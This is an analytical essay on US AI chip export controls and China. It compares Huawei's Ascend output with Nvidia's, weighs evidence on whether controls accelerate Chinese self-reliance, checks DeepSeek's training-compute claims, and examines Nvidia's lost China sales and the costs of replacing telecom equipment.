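Epoch AI estimated in a September 2026 study that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's figure for 2026 is about 5.9 million. The difference in computing power is much greater, because the newest Ascend, the 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the share is 6%.

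A separate calculation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gave a similar result. It assumed that Huawei would produce 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and concluded that they would provide only 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's computing power in those years. The think tank described these assumptions as very aggressive, and the 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch now thinks Huawei made that many. Forecasters had underestimated how quickly Huawei could expand, but Nvidia grew so fast that the ratio of Huawei's computing power to Nvidia's hardly changed.

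Fabrication is one limit on Huawei's processors, because SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes them, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips use. Epoch expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead in density until 2030. SMIC also has more trouble than TSMC making large dies without defects, which is probably why Huawei used smaller dies in the Ascend 950 than in its predecessor.

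High-bandwidth memory is a tighter limit for now. Of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026, only about 240,000 will contain Chinese-made memory of this kind. Half will use a slower type, and the remaining 510,000 or so depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled afterwards. Chinese companies had built up more than 10 million stacks, and Epoch thinks they will use them up this year.

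Epoch splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing power is about 200-fold for 2026 (73 × 2.7), and Epoch forecasts a lead of about 100-fold for 2028 (11 × 9). The gap in memory supply should shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold as Chinese memory makers catch up, but Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per unit of memory should grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. These forecasts rely on industry estimates of how fast CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will expand.

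Comparing chips by arithmetic speed exaggerates Huawei's weakness at generating text, where memory speed often matters more. The better version of the Ascend 950 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, slightly faster than an H100. Epoch guesses that it will cost about half as much as Nvidia's B300, which reads twice as fast, so a buyer might get the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei can also link far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. But its software is much less mature, so customers get less than the hardware's rated performance.

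Some of Huawei's progress also came from a failure of enforcement. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the chips TSMC made for Huawei through go-betweens provided as much computing power as about a million H100s, more than Epoch expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

Since Huawei can't fill the gap, China's computing power depends heavily on which American chips Washington allows it to buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined a proposal to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip. It estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from Nvidia's best chips at the time, which Chinese subsidies could easily cover. Washington has not approved such sales, but the estimate suggests that one licensing decision could undo much of what the controls have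 achieved.

### Do controls speed up self-reliance?

Critics of export controls say they hurt China now but strengthen it later. Before the controls, Tencent had little reason to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, because Nvidia's were better and Tencent's programmers already knew how to use them. Once Tencent can't buy enough from Nvidia, it has to buy from Huawei. Huawei then has income to spend on research and demanding customers who find the faults in its software. Chinese officials can also justify larger subsidies by pointing to a foreign threat.

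Rhodium Group concluded in December 2024 that American controls had so far accelerated China's campaign to make its own chips, and noted that BIS had reluctantly acknowledged this. Rhodium also found that the combined sales of China's five largest listed chip toolmakers had grown at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the previous nine quarters. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reported that Chinese companies had delivered 1.65 million AI chips.

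China's effort to build its own chip industry began before the American controls but grew after them. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed to replace foreign components in many industries. A common argument is that China would therefore have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, as it came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without an American embargo. This argument looks stronger than it is when only the controls since October 2022 are counted, because Washington had already cut off the telecom company ZTE for a time in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Beijing set up a second, larger chip fund a few months after the Huawei listing, and a third, larger still, in 2024.

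The Congressional Research Service notes that American companies' largely open trade with China before 2018 allowed China to develop some competitive capabilities. Chinese chipmakers would therefore have made progress even without controls.

To settle the argument, a researcher would need to know how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without the controls. The nearest substitute is to compare products that Washington restricted with similar ones that it didn't:

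effect of controls = change in restricted products − change in unrestricted products

Suppose Chinese companies' share of their home market rose from 10% to 25% in restricted tools and from 20% to 28% in unrestricted ones. The estimated effect of the restrictions would be the difference between the two increases, 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if nothing else affected the two groups differently, but Beijing deliberately directs subsidies to whatever Washington restricts. Chinese buyers also stockpiled foreign tools before each new rule, which held back domestic suppliers for a while. Since 2025 Beijing has also kept out Nvidia's chips, so the American controls alone don't account for Huawei's recent sales.

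Rhodium's 30% growth figure has a similar problem. It covers a period that starts nine quarters before late 2024, roughly when the controls began, so it doesn't show whether the toolmakers were growing more slowly before then.

Controls can at first increase purchases of the equipment they target, because buyers stockpile it, contrary to what both sides of this argument expect. According to Rhodium Group, the average price of lithography systems imported into China rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, compared with about 20% worldwide for similar machines from ASML, the Dutch market leader. Chinese factories had shifted to much more advanced machines while they could still buy them. They remain large customers, and the three biggest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools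 via Southeast Asia*.

The controls probably made China try harder and gave its companies customers they would not otherwise have won, but limited how good their products could be. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 still contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. If SMIC overcomes its lithography problem in the 2030s, however, critics of the controls will have a much stronger case.

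### DeepSeek

In early 2025 many people took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading American models of the time. DeepSeek said the final training run had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on its 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost $5.6 million.

The claim about chip-hours is easy to check roughly. Training a language model takes about this many operations:

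6 × weights used for each token × number of tokens

DeepSeek's figures for training V3 give no reason to suspect that it secretly used chips better than the H800. The company said the model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and used 37 billion of its weights for each one. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. H800s running at their peak 16-bit speed could have performed 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek therefore needed to run the chips at about a third of that speed, which is ordinary for a well-run cluster.

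According to DeepSeek's own paper, the $5.6 million covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including around 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell in China. SemiAnalysis did not publish evidence that outsiders could check, and Nvidia later said its review showed that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s rather than H100s. Both accounts are compatible with a final run on 2,048 chips.

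DeepSeek's V3 is better evidence about the first version of the controls than about the current one. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, and RAND blames that gap in the 2022 rule for DeepSeek's rise. A model released in December 2024 may still be running on chips bought two years before, so a control's effect on models can take a long time to show.

DeepSeek's later troubles fit the view that chips still matter. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

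In February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed the company to sell in China. EximGuru's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official declined to say how the US government knew, so the claim remains an accusation by one side. If it is true, the controls failed to keep the chips from one of the companies they were most meant to restrain. It would also mean that DeepSeek still needed American chips badly enough to break the rules to get them.

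DeepSeek showed that clever engineering can make up for some missing hardware. Hardware still matters, because DeepSeek published many of its methods and an American company with ten times as many chips could use them too.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

The measured gap between American and Chinese AI models depends heavily on the test. In a public contest where users vote for the better answer, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Voters may not notice a difference that only shows up in hard problems. In January 2026 Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Both figures predate the models of late 2026.

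Chinese AI developers trail American ones by several months, which looks small next to the American advantage in computing power of about seven to one. One reason is that followers need less computing power, because they can read published research and skip experiments that failed. American companies also accuse Chinese rivals of training on American models' outputs.

We can't tell from Chinese companies' seven-month lag what effect the controls had. The index begins its comparison in 2023, after the controls had started, so it has no earlier period for comparison. The controls succeeded if Chinese companies would otherwise have drawn level, but achieved nothing on this measure if those companies would have been seven months behind anyway.

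Computing power also limits how many people a company can serve once it has a model. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices in China and the practice of giving models away explain some of the gap, so a shortage of chips cannot account for all of it.

### Nvidia's lost sales

Nvidia's sales in China rose during the first two years of controls. Its annual reports put revenue from China, including Hong Kong, at $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023, $10.3 billion the next year and $17.1 billion the year after. China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%, mostly because sales elsewhere grew even faster. Chinese customers bought the H800 and then the H20 instead of Nvidia's best chips.

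Sales collapsed in 2025, when first Washington and then Beijing stood in the way.

| Period | Washington | Beijing | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | Allowed the H20 but not better chips | Let the H20 in | $17.1 billion, all products |
| May to July 2025 | Required licences for the H20 and had issued none | Began to discourage purchases | No H20s |
| August to October 2025 | Allowed H20 sales for a 15% share | Told companies to avoid the H20 | About $50 million of H20s |
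| December 2025 to February 2026 | Allowed the H200 | Blocked it, then approved some purchases | No H200s by 24 February |
| August to October 2026 | Had approved hundreds of thousands of chips | Let in small quantities of H200s | $2.4 billion of Hopper products |

A sale needs permission from both governments, so the stricter one determines how many chips arrive. In the second row, that was mainly the United States. *Nvidia says it's missing out on China sales as it awaits guidelines* (Duffy, 2025) reports that Nvidia expected export controls to cost it $8 billion in revenue that quarter. In late August, the company said it still could not resume sales because Washington had not written rules for the 15% payment.

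By the third row, the main obstacle had changed. Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, blamed missing orders on "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", according to a transcript from Motley Fool (2025). The $50 million figure comes from VectorShift, which summarises company results. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that the top US export enforcement official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold an H200 to China. Trump had announced more than two months earlier that he would allow the sales.

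The fall from $17.1 billion therefore cannot be attributed to export controls alone. When both governments forbid a sale, lifting one ban would not allow it, so neither ban is the only cause. When Washington permits the sale of a chip and Beijing blocks it, the direct cause is the Chinese restriction. American controls may still be an indirect cause, because Beijing learned from them not to rely on American suppliers, but Nvidia's accounts do not show the size of that effect.

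Even the figures for 2026 don't fit together well. At about $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 89,000 H200s. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says that around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, which would be worth about $16 billion at that price. American officials had reported minimal exports as late as July. Purchases through server makers in other countries might explain the difference, or the Hong Kong count might be too high. If the count is right, Beijing was keeping nearly as much computing power off the mainland as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, by Epoch's central estimate.

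Nvidia has so far lost sales in China without losing income. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company's revenue doubled to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and that the Chinese Hopper sales made up about 2% of it. Demand exceeds what Nvidia can produce. The Institute for Progress quotes Huang as saying in March that the company was "going to be short" even after selling at least $1 trillion of its newer chips through 2027. A chip that a Chinese company can't buy usually goes to someone else. In mid-2025, for example, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

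The commercial danger is that Chinese customers won't come back when supply improves. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, but he was campaigning for permission to sell there. Jefferies' estimate of the remote-access rule's cost to Nvidia is only a forecast.

The H200 offer also gave Washington little leverage. Beijing would make a concession for permission to buy the chip only if it wanted Chinese companies to have it, and it left most of the H200s in a warehouse.

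### The cost and benefit of replacing network equipment

The costs of removing Chinese telecom equipment are much better known than the benefits. By 2022 the FCC had approved about $5 billion in claims from small American operators for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so the FCC at first paid operators about 40% of their approved costs. Some operators warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress authorised another $3.08 billion in December 2024. The British government estimated in 2020 that its decisions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

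The ban on new foreign routers has no comparable replacement cost, because nobody has to replace a router that still works. Households will face higher prices or fewer choices, and any price increase will be hard to separate from the effects of tariffs and memory chip prices. The $4.4 billion that exempted companies have promised to invest is meant to support American industry and isn't a measure of whether networks are safer.

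The FCC's reports to Congress on the replacement programme cover money spent and equipment removed. The agencies that asked for the router ban cited past hacking campaigns. This evidence doesn't measure whether intrusions have changed, so it can't show whether the restrictions have improved security.

A study could compare intrusions at operators that removed Huawei equipment with those at similar operators that never had any, before and after the removal, but it would be difficult to do well. Operators may not discover an intrusion for years, and they look harder after a scandal, so the number of known intrusions can rise while the real number falls. Most of the American operators in the programme are also small and rural, and may never have interested Chinese intelligence much.

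The Salt Typhoon hackers used known flaws in American products, so removing Chinese equipment isn't enough to secure a network. An operator that had replaced all its Huawei equipment but not updated its Cisco routers would still have been exposed.

A count of past intrusions can't show that the replacement programme was a waste, because part of its purpose was to stop Beijing from using Huawei to shut down American networks in a war. But spending $5 billion on that risk leaves less for updating old equipment, where the known break-ins have happened. China is also removing foreign computers from its government offices, and it publishes even less information for judging whether that is worth the money.
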